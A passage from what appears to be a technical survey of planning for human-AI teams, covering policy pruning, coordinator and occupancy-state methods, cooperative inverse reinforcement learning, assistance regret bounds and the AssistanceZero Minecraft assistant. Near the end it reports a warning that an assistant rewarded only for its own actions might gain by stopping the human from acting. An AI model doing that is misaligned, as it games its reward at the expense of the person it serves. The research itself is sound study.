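In a POMDP, a planner can delete a tree if, for every belief about the state, some other tree does at least as well. In a team, the human is also uncertain about which tree the AI will follow, so her belief has to cover both the state and the AI's remaining trees. The algorithm deletes her tree $p$ if some lottery over her other trees has an expected value of at least $v(s,p,q)$ for every state $s$ and every remaining AI tree $q$. A linear program can find such a lottery or show that none exists. Each deletion leaves the partner with fewer trees to consider, which may allow the algorithm to delete some of the partner's trees too, so it alternates between the players until it can delete nothing more.

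The File Deletion Game shows how this works. The values below are averages over the four combinations of version and code.

1. The assistant has nine policies. Running legacy code adds 1/2 and stopping adds 0, whatever the human does, so we can delete every policy that stops on legacy code. Running and stopping are both worth 0 on modern code, so we need only one of them and can delete running. Four policies remain.
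2. Against these four, a human who approves on both versions always does at least as well as one who refuses on both. Deleting the second policy leaves her with three.
3. An assistant that always asks earns −1/2, 1 and 1/2 against a human who approves on 1.0 only, on 2.0 only and on both. Suppose it instead runs legacy code and tosses a coin to decide whether to ask about modern code or stop. It then earns −1/8, 9/8 and 1/2, so we can delete always asking.

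No further deletions are possible, and 9 of the original 36 pairs remain. They include both the optimal pair and the equilibrium worth 3/4, so the last step is to compare the remaining pairs directly. In a longer game, the algorithm builds the later steps before the probability of each state is known, so it has to compare trees state by state rather than on average, and can delete fewer of them.

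When the players share a payoff, deletion never removes every optimal pair. If an optimal pair uses a deleted tree, replacing that tree with the lottery does not lower the payoff, so at least one tree in the lottery does as well as the deleted one. Early deletions save the most work. If the algorithm can delete half of a player's eight two-step trees, it builds 32 three-step trees instead of 128, and at most 2,048 four-step trees instead of 32,768.

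Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on the broadcast channel, where two nodes try to send messages without colliding. After a node sends a message, its buffer refills with probability 0.9 for one node and 0.1 for the other. With 2 gigabytes of memory, the full algorithm reached a horizon of 4, while a version that deleted no policies reached 3. At horizon 4, the full algorithm kept about 1% of the policies that the other version would have needed. The optimal pair earned 3.89 out of a possible 4 when both buffers started full.

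Trees cannot represent policies for a game that never ends, so Bernstein and colleagues later used finite-state controllers. These are small machines that choose an action based on their current memory state and move to another memory state after each observation. In principle, their algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the optimal payoff in finite time, but it usually runs out of resources first, so they also give a heuristic version that makes assumptions about what the other players will do.

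### A coordinator who sees only what both players know

Players often have some information in common, such as a shared document or a public announcement. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, show how a planner can use it. They divide each player's information at step $t$ into common information $c_t$, which both players have and neither forgets, and private information, $\ell^H_t$ for the human and $\ell^A_t$ for the AI. They then imagine a coordinator who sees only $c_t$ and gives each player a prescription, a rule that maps private information to an action. The coordinator faces a POMDP with these parts:

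- The hidden state is $(s_t, \ell^H_t, \ell^A_t)$, the state of the world together with what each player privately knows.
- An action is a pair of prescriptions $(\gamma^H, \gamma^A)$.
- An observation $z_t$ is whatever becomes common information after step $t$.
- The belief $b_t$ is a probability distribution over the hidden state, given $c_t$ and the coordinator's earlier prescriptions.

The best achievable payoff from step $t$ onwards satisfies the Bellman equation

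$$V_t(b) = \max_{\gamma^H,\,\gamma^A}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R\big(s_t, \gamma^H(\ell^H_t), \gamma^A(\ell^A_t)\big) + V_{t+1}\big(\eta(b, \gamma^H, \gamma^A, z_t)\big)\ \Big|\ b_t = b\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the Bayes' rule update and $V_{T+1} = 0$ after the last step $T$.

The coordinator's calculations use only common information, so the human and the AI can each do them without an actual coordinator and apply their own half of the result, provided they have agreed on a solution in advance. Conversely, a coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies from the original game. The two problems therefore have the same optimal payoff.

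The equation also shows that some optimal policy uses only a player's own private information and the common belief $b_t$, so the players can discard the common history once they have updated the belief. Nayyar and colleagues note that studying one player's best responses would not reveal this. If the partner's policy depended on the whole common history, a best response might have to depend on it too.

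In their simplest example, two controllers each see a shared bit and a private bit, then choose between two actions. Each has $2^4 = 16$ policies, so there are 256 pairs. A coordinator who sees the shared bit can solve the problem separately for each of its two values. Each controller then has four prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs for each value and 32 in all.

In the File Deletion Game, the players share no observations before the assistant acts. The coordinator's belief assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of version and code. The assistant has $3^2 = 9$ prescriptions and the human has $2^2 = 4$. If the coordinator must choose both at the start, the Bellman equation is a single maximum over all 36 pairs, which is the search we started with.

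Splitting the game into two steps helps a little, because the assistant's question is common information. The coordinator can wait until the assistant asks, update its belief about the code, and only then choose the human's prescription. Working backwards, it first finds the best answers for each belief it might have:

| Code, given that the assistant asked | Best prescription for the human | Expected payoff |
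|---|---|---|
| Legacy | approve on 1.0 only | 3/2 |
| Modern | approve on 2.0 only | 5/2 |
| Either, with equal probability | approve on 2.0 only | 1 |

The coordinator then compares the assistant's nine prescriptions. The best one is to run legacy code and ask about modern code, for a payoff of $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac52 = \tfrac74$. The whole calculation takes 21 evaluations instead of 36, with 12 at the second step and 9 at the first. The coordinator's belief after a question depends on the prescription it gave the assistant, so it also accounts for what the question implies.

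The weakness of the method is the number of possible prescriptions. A player with $m$ actions and $n$ possible private records has $m^n$ prescriptions. If the players share nothing, a player with two actions who has made ten binary observations has 1,024 possible records, and so $2^{1024}$ prescriptions for a single step.

### Occupancy states

If the players have no common information, the coordinator's belief is a distribution over the hidden state and both players' complete histories. Researchers call this an occupancy state. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) describes it from the point of view of a trusted third party who plans for everyone. This planner knows which rules it has given the players but not what they have privately seen.

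Let $\sigma_t(s, h)$ be the probability that the state is $s$ and the players' joint history is $h$. The planner's rules determine the joint action $a$ that follows $h$, so

$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s', (h, a, o)\big) = \sum_s \sigma_t(s,h)\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; O(o \mid s', a),$$

where $o$ is the pair of new observations. Nothing in this formula is random from the planner's point of view. Once it has chosen the rules, it can calculate every later occupancy state before play begins. If some observations are public, the planner also conditions on those.

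Cunha and colleagues prove that, in a finite-horizon game with a common payoff, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the occupancy state. They credit the result to Dibangoye and colleagues and give a simpler proof. Suppose we fix a pair of policies $\pi$ for the remaining steps, and let $v^\pi_t(s,h)$ be its expected reward from state $s$ and history $h$. Its value in occupancy state $\sigma$ is then a weighted average, which is linear in $\sigma$. The optimal value is the largest of these averages,

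$$V^*_t(\sigma) = \max_\pi \sum_{s,\,h} \sigma(s,h)\, v^\pi_t(s,h),$$

and it is enough to consider finitely many deterministic pairs. The maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex.

We can see this in the File Deletion Game by changing the probability $x$ that the human has version 1.0. The optimal pair from the original game, in which $x = 1/2$, has an expected payoff of $2 - x/2$. If the assistant instead stops on legacy code, and the players otherwise do the same, the payoff is $\tfrac52(1 - x)$. No other pair ever beats both, so

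$$V^*(x) = \max\big(2 - \tfrac{x}{2},\ \tfrac52(1-x)\big).$$

The graph is two straight lines that meet at $x = 1/4$. When $x < 1/4$, version 1.0 is too rare for legacy code to be worth running.

Convexity lets a planner use its evaluation of one pair of policies as a lower bound on the optimal value for every occupancy state. But this convexity concerns the planner's information and doesn't satisfy Radner's theorem, which requires the payoff to be concave in the players' actions. A search that improves one policy at a time can therefore still get stuck at a poor equilibrium.

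Choosing the rules still takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to pick one for each player at every step and the number of possible pairs is enormous. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) has the planner choose the rules one player at a time, and proves that the optimal value functions remain piecewise linear and convex.

Other exact solvers divide the choice even further. They search forwards through partly completed policies and give each an upper bound on the reward it could still collect, such as the value if the players shared all their information from then on. They always extend the partial policy with the highest bound. When a complete pair has the highest bound, it must be optimal, because no alternative could achieve more.

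*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) compares two ways to extend a policy in a game with two players, three actions and two observations. A search that fixes both players' rules for a whole step has 9 options at the first step, 81 at the second and 6,561 at the third. A search that fixes the action for one history at a time never has more than three options, but it has to make more choices in sequence. It can also abandon a bad policy before filling in the rest of the step.

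### Information structures that make planning easier

Games are easier when their information is partially nested, a condition Ho and Chu introduced in 1972. Under this condition, if one player's action affects what the other sees, the other player also has the information behind that action. A player who knows its partner's policy can therefore work out the action and learns nothing new from it, so neither player has a reason to signal through actions.

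When a partially nested game has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, it reduces to one in which no player's action affects any player's information, so Radner's theorem applies. Nayyar and colleagues note that at least one optimal strategy is then affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Witsenhausen's problem is not partially nested because the second controller does not see the initial state, which the first controller uses to choose its action. The File Deletion Game is not partially nested either, but it would be if the assistant had to include the type of code in its question.

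Partial nesting removes the need to signal but does not make every game easy to solve. Finding an optimal pair for the MAX-CUT game is NP-hard, even though that game requires no signalling.

Sharing information after a delay also limits the problem. Suppose each player has two actions and receives one of two observations before each action, and each learns everything the other has seen and done $d$ steps later. A player's private information then consists of its last $d$ observations, since the earlier ones are common and its own recent actions follow from the prescriptions. The number of prescriptions depends on the delay but not on the length of the game:

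| Delay in steps | Private records per player | Prescriptions per player | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |

With periodic sharing, private records grow until the next exchange and are then emptied. An AI agent that gives its user a complete report at regular intervals would fit this pattern if the user also told the agent everything she had seen. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists delayed and periodic sharing among the special cases for which researchers had already used variants of the coordinator argument.

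Mahajan (2010) applied the coordinator method to a broadcast channel with two users and binary feedback. Given the feedback, a user's past buffer states are redundant, so its private information doesn't grow over time. The coordinator's dynamic program then has countably many states and finitely many actions. Mahajan identified an optimal policy for the case where messages arrive at the same rate for both users.

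With full sharing, the players exchange their new observations before every action. Neither then has private information, so a prescription is just an action, and the coordinator's belief, which both players can compute, covers only the state of the world. Its problem is therefore an ordinary POMDP in which each action is a pair $(a^H, a^A)$ and each observation is a pair $(o^H, o^A)$. In a one-round off-switch game, sharing in one direction is enough. Garber and colleagues show that if either player can communicate its entire observation, the other can make the decision alone.

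Real communication often falls between no sharing and full sharing. In the semi-decentralised model of Al-Husseini and colleagues, players share their records with a probability that may depend on the state and on their own actions, so they may choose actions partly to get back in touch. Each player has a policy for when it is out of contact, and players in contact follow a joint policy based on a shared memory. The model includes both full sharing and no sharing as special cases, so its worst case is as hard as an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

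Al-Husseini and colleagues computed optimal payoffs for several test problems. In the tiger problem, two players stand in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. They can listen for noisy clues or open a door, and if both listen, they have a 75% chance of sharing their records. In the medical evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must collect a patient and take them to a hospital. The aircraft and boat can communicate only when one has arrived at a site and the other is about to arrive.

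| Problem and horizon | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 8 steps | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 steps | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Box pushing, 5 steps | 107.7 | 109.1 | 109.1 |
| Firefighting, 5 steps | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |

Partial sharing achieves 96% of the full-sharing payoff in the evacuation problem but only 57% in the tiger problem. In the firefighting problem, even full sharing hardly helps. Sharing can also make planning much faster. For the tiger problem with 10 steps, the solver needed 271 seconds without sharing and less than one second with partial sharing. But this speedup is not reliable. For the evacuation problem with 8 steps, the solver finished in 156 seconds without sharing and ran out of memory with partial sharing.

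### Giving up the guarantee of an optimal pair

If the players have long private histories and rarely share them, a designer may have to accept a policy pair that is good but not optimal. Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration, which Sinha and colleagues published in April 2026, gives each player a small, fixed number of memory states instead of a full history. It starts with random policies and improves them one player at a time. This can easily lead to a poor equilibrium, but two changes make that less likely.

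One is to make the players optimistic at first. Instead of the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[X]$, the method maximises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards when $\lambda > 0$. Suppose two players earn 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 if they choose differently. If each starts by choosing $a$ 90% of the time, ordinary best responses lead to a payoff of 2, because $a$ is worth 0.8 on average and $b$ is worth −8.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the values are about 1.9 for $a$ and 3.7 for $b$, so the first player switches to $b$, the other follows, and they earn 6.

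Optimism can also mislead. In the File Deletion Game, a risk-seeking assistant prefers running modern code to stopping, although both are worth 0 on average. The method therefore gradually reduces $\lambda$ to 0 and finishes by maximising the ordinary expected reward.

The other change is to update policies cautiously. Each new policy mixes the old one with the improved one, so the players keep trying different actions for longer. This matters because a player cannot learn how to respond in a situation that never arises. For example, the human cannot learn how to answer the assistant's questions if the assistant never asks any.

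Sinha and colleagues compared their method with FB-HSVI, which searches over occupancy states, and PF-MAA\*, a fast tree search with no guarantee of optimality. They allowed each player only two memory states and reported the best of five random starts.

| Problem and horizon | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA\* | Two memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 steps | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| Tiger, 100 steps | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
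| Box pushing, 10 steps | 223.74 | 224.28 | 223.78 |
| Box pushing, 50 steps | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers, 100 steps | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

The method is competitive except on the tiger problem, where the players need to remember more of what they have heard. Four memory states raise the payoff there from 120 to 152 over 100 steps, while a single state, which amounts to no memory, gives −123. In the larger box-pushing and Mars rover problems, players with no memory do nearly as well as players with several states. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a problem's difficulty depends as much on the memory it requires as on its size. In box pushing with 4 steps, the full method earns 98.17, but removing either or both of the changes to the search reduces the payoff to below 20.

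The running time grows polynomially with the size of the game and the number of memory states. For any fixed $\lambda$, no update lowers the objective, and the process converges to a pair in which neither player can gain by changing its rule at a single step. When $\lambda$ is 0, this guarantee applies to the ordinary expected payoff. The guarantee does not rule out the File Deletion equilibrium worth 3/4, because neither player can improve on that pair by changing its own policy alone.

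## The easier case in which only the human's goal is hidden

If the assistant in the File Deletion Game showed the human its code before asking for approval, her version number would be the only private information, and she would no longer have to guess what the assistant had seen.

The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game has this one-sided structure over many rounds, with the human's goal parameter $\theta$ as the only hidden information. The assistant has to infer $\theta$, but the human can compute its belief about $\theta$ exactly because she knows the prior, her policy and her past actions, which together determine that belief.

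### From two players to one POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to turn the game into a POMDP with the coordinator method. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator simply gives it an action $a^A$. The human's only private information is $\theta$, so the coordinator gives her a rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to each possible goal. The POMDP has these parts:

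- The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states.
- An action is a pair $(\delta, a^A)$, so there are $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |\mathcal{A}^A|$ actions.
- An observation consists of the human's action and the next state.

After the human takes action $a^H$, the belief about her goal changes from $b$ to

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta') = a^H]},$$

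where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The update discards every goal for which her rule prescribes a different action.

Unlike in a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state includes no private histories, so its size doesn't depend on how long the game lasts. There is therefore an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and her goal. This makes the problem much easier than a general Dec-POMDP, but the number of actions in the new POMDP still grows exponentially with the number of goals.

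### Teaching at a small cost

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The robot knows only that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she valued more. If $\theta = 0.49$, she would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she preferred staples and make 90 more, for a total payoff of $92 \times 0.51 = 46.92$. But if she makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is $1 + 50 = 51$. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

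In the optimal pair, she makes one of each when 51 is at least $92\theta$ and at least $92(1-\theta)$, so when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if she were alone, but if she understands how the robot learns, she has a reason to act differently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot on a grid and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who approximated the best response to the robot's learning method also visited other valuable areas, so the robot inferred the reward function more accurately and chose better routes.

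### Calculating the human's choice instead of searching for it

The POMDP's action space quickly becomes unmanageable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. At every step, a human and a robot each add one ingredient or wait, and they earn a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. With three ingredients, each player has four actions. With five possible recipes, the human has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ decision rules, and pairing these with the robot's four actions gives the POMDP 4,096 actions.

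Malik and colleagues avoid listing her rules. Suppose a planner is working backwards and considers a robot plan that takes action $a^A$ now and continues with plan $v(a^H)$ after the human's action $a^H$. The human knows the state and her goal, so nothing that matters is hidden from her. The planner can calculate her best action for each goal separately:

$$\alpha(s, \theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

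Here $\alpha(s,\theta)$ is the value of the whole plan and $\alpha_{v(a^H)}$ is the value of its continuation. The maximum replaces the search over rules, which shrinks the action space to $|\mathcal{A}^A|$ (4 in the example) and reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

With two ingredients, they measured these times:

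| Possible recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

For three recipes, the new method is about 3,500 times faster. Approximate solvers also benefit, and Malik and colleagues solved a game with about $10^{10}$ states.

In some solutions, the human subtly teaches the robot her goal. Suppose she wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with meat. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits instead of adding bread, because bread suits both recipes and waiting is the clearer signal. If they have two rounds, they can still finish the sandwich, which needs only three of their four moves.

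The same update works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her action probabilities depend on how valuable each action is to her. In simulations with four recipes, a human who taught this way got the right meal 94% of the time, and 91% of the time if she sometimes made mistakes. A human who acted as if she were alone succeeded 70% of the time without mistakes and 41% with them. These figures are averages over robots trained with different models of the human.

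Real people may not teach like this, so Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 participants. Each worked with a robot that expected teaching and one that did not, and knew which was which. The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the one that expected teaching did significantly better with five. Ten participants preferred it. Most of the 12 had technical backgrounds and the tasks lasted only two steps, so the study is weak evidence about longer tasks or other users.

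### Learning a good pair over many rounds

The planner still has to choose the assistant's reply to each human action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied this problem in July 2026 in a game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the human sees a goal $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and replies, and both receive a reward $r(a^H, a^A; \theta_t)$ between 0 and 1. The goal may change from round to round. Afterwards, the human can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned, while the assistant learns only the reward for the actions they took.

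They measure the pair's performance by its assistance regret, which compares its total reward with that of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^T r\big(\pi^H(\theta_t),\, \pi^A(\pi^H(\theta_t));\, \theta_t\big) - \sum_{t=1}^T r(a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward eventually reaches at least $\alpha$ times the best pair's average.

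With $N$ goals, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ deterministic pairs. But once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human can choose the best action for each goal separately. If goal $\theta$ occurs in a share $p(\theta)$ of the rounds, the best average reward with assistant policy $\pi^A$ is

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \max_{a^H}\, r\big(a^H, \pi^A(a^H); \theta\big).$$

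This is a weighted sum of maxima, one for each goal. The human's policy no longer appears in it, so the only remaining choice is the assistant's replies.

Suppose a human is equally likely to want tea, coffee or water. She can raise only her left or right hand, and the assistant then brings one drink. They score 1 if it is the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. If the assistant brings tea for the left hand and coffee for the right, she can get tea or coffee when she wants it but never water, so they score 2/3 on average. If the assistant brings tea for both hands, they average 1/3. No policy pair can average more than 2/3, because two replies can cover at most two of the three goals.

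Replies have diminishing returns. "Left hand, tea" is worth 1/3 by itself, and so is "right hand, tea", but together they are still worth only 1/3. A new reply helps only with goals for which it beats every existing reply, so it never helps more when the assistant already has more replies. A function with this property is called submodular. The assistant must maximise a submodular function by choosing exactly one reply for each human action, and good approximation methods exist for this kind of problem.

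Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first allow fractional replies, such as a third of each drink in each hand. Each goal then gets a total of 2/3 of the right drink, which is below the cap of 1, so the fractional solution is worth 2/3. They then turn the fractions into actual replies at random. If we choose a drink for each hand independently, at least one hand brings tea with probability $1 - (2/3)^2 = 5/9$, and the same is true of coffee and water. The pair therefore earns 5/9 on average, or 83% of the fractional value.

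The loss can be larger with more human actions. If each of $k$ actions produces the right reply with probability $1/k$, the chance that at least one does is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$. This falls towards $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ as $k$ grows but stays above it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate rounding method with the same guarantee. Their algorithms therefore achieve low regret for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, in time polynomial in the number of goals, actions and rounds.

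The analysis so far assumes that one planner controls both players. When the human and the assistant learn separately, the human still sees every goal, so she can run the planner's algorithm herself and play her half of the result. The assistant keeps a separate learning routine for each of her actions and learns from the rewards which reply works. Whenever she changes her policy, the assistant has to do some relearning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore combine a planning algorithm that rarely changes policy with a learning routine that adapts quickly. This combination gives a regret of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

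The players can reduce the regret to order $T^{1/2}$ if they agree on a code in advance. Before changing her policy, the human performs an agreed sequence of actions, then encodes the assistant's new policy in further actions. To cut the average regret per round to a tenth, the players need about 100 times as many rounds with the code and 10,000 times as many without it. No algorithm can improve on $T^{1/2}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

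These results require the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. Suppose instead that an adversary chooses each drink after observing the players' past behaviour. For each hand, at most one drink can have a probability above 1/2, so at least one of the three drinks has a probability of at most 1/2 for both hands. If the adversary always chooses such a drink, the players earn at most 1/2 on average, while the best fixed pair in hindsight earns at least 2/3. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, whatever algorithm the players use.

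### Why no efficient algorithm guarantees more

The factor $1 - 1/e$ is the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee, under a standard assumption about complexity. To prove this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues start from the maximum coverage problem, which asks which $k$ sets from a given collection together contain the most elements. They turn it into an assistance game as follows:

1. Each element is a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely.
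2. Each set is an action for the assistant, which earns 1 if the set contains the goal and 0 otherwise.
3. The human has $k$ actions, which serve only as signals.

An assistant policy chooses one set for each signal, so it chooses at most $k$ sets. The human can get a reward for a goal exactly when at least one of the chosen sets contains it. The optimal payoff is therefore the largest share of elements that $k$ sets can cover. The drinks game is a small example, with three sets of one element each and $k = 2$.

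Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover every element from collections in which no $k$ sets cover more than slightly above $1 - 1/e$ of the elements. Suppose an efficient learning algorithm had low regret for some $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$. We could run it on randomly drawn goals for a polynomial number of rounds and check the policy pairs it produced. At least one pair would probably earn more than the lower threshold if a full cover existed, and no pair could if it didn't.

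This test would put every problem in NP into RP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised algorithm never wrongly answers yes and has at least a fixed chance of answering yes when it should. Most complexity theorists believe that RP is smaller than NP. Deciding which goals the assistant should serve can therefore be hard when there are too few signals for all of them, even if only the human's goal is hidden.

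### Goals that one action can reveal

When there are enough signals, a single action may be all the assistant needs. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which the human can reveal her goal immediately and at no cost. In their example, a human and a robot build a four-block shape and have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places her block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1:

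| Human's block | Robot's block | Payoff if she wants wide | Payoff if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

A literal-minded robot interprets her action as if she were building alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would have to place her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, either position would do, so the robot expects the side half the time. Suppose its initial belief in the wide shape is $b$. After she places a block at the side, its belief is

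$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief cannot exceed it even if the robot assumes the human never makes mistakes. The ceiling is below 1/2 whenever $b < 1/3$. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top, the robot completes the tall shape by placing its block at the side. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac describe such a robot as incorrigible in the short term.

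A robot that expects the human to teach can do better. A human who predicts how the literal-minded robot will respond prefers the top if she wants the tall shape, because a block at the side might mislead the robot, and the side if she wants the wide shape. A robot that expects this behaviour takes "side" to mean wide and "top" to mean tall, and the pair earns 2 whatever the robot's initial belief. With $b = 0.2$, the literal-minded robot always builds the tall shape, and the pair earns an average of 1.6.

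This argument needs the imagined literal-minded robot to make occasional mistakes. If it never made mistakes and $b$ were below 1/3, it would complete the tall shape after either placement. The human would have no reason to prefer either position, so her choice would carry no information. Occasional mistakes break the tie, because the robot is less sure of the tall shape after "side" than after "top" and so places its own block at the side more often. As the mistakes become rarer, her advantage from choosing the right signal shrinks exponentially, and she has to be more and more precise to act on it.

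Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of best responses, starting from the literal-minded robot, reaches an optimal pair if two conditions hold:

- Every goal has at least one best signalling action, and none of its best signalling actions is also best for another goal.
- Every such action still allows the pair to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Under these conditions, the robot learns the goal after one action and the pair achieves the full-information payoff. No pair can achieve more, so this one is optimal. Given the full-information values, an algorithm can check the conditions and find the policies in time proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^H| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^A|$.

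The drinks game fails the first condition because the human has three possible goals but only two gestures to signal them. The paperclip game fails the second because a human with $\theta = 0.49$ has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the better signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave open how to extend the method to actions that only narrow down the possible goals.

In their experiment, they calculated the robots' beliefs in the block-building example for various initial beliefs and levels of human error, without human participants. As the assumed error rate fell, the literal-minded robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the belief of the robot that expects teaching approached 1. From an initial belief of 0.01 in the wide shape, the ceiling is only about 0.02. But if a real person wanted the tall shape and happened to start at the side, the robot that expects teaching would give them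 the wide one.

### A building assistant with $10^{400}$ possible goals

Exact methods cannot handle a realistic number of goals. *AssistanceZero* presents an approximate method and tests it in a version of the video game Minecraft, where a human and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the human sees. The world is a grid of 1,100 cells with ten types of block, including air, which allows roughly $10^{400}$ goals and more than 20,000 actions. The reward rises by 1 for each correct change to a block and falls by 1 for each incorrect change.

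The method fixes a model of the human and approximates the assistant's best response to it, rather than looking for an optimal pair, so the result depends on how accurate the model is. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward built far faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning gave the best compromise.

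An assistant trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped the human in this game. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the players then no longer shared a payoff. *AssistanceZero* warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

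The AssistanceZero method separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the human's next action and the probability of each block type in each cell of the goal house. These block probabilities are about 11,000 numbers, which replace a belief over $10^{400}$ houses and are enough to estimate the reward for placing or breaking a block. A tree search then uses the network's predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

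The method was compared with PPO, and with two assistants that learned by imitation. One of these, the pretrained assistant, learned to predict a simulated human's building actions without seeing the plan. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. All the results are for houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

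| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
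| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison omits an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows fine-tuning when chatbots are trained. Human raters would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, which are hard to evaluate in isolation.

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, and then alone and with three assistants in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

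## When the human and the AI have not agreed on a pair

The two policies in an optimal pair work well together, but either may work badly with a different partner. If a game has several optimal pairs, a player can know the game perfectly and still not know which policy to follow.

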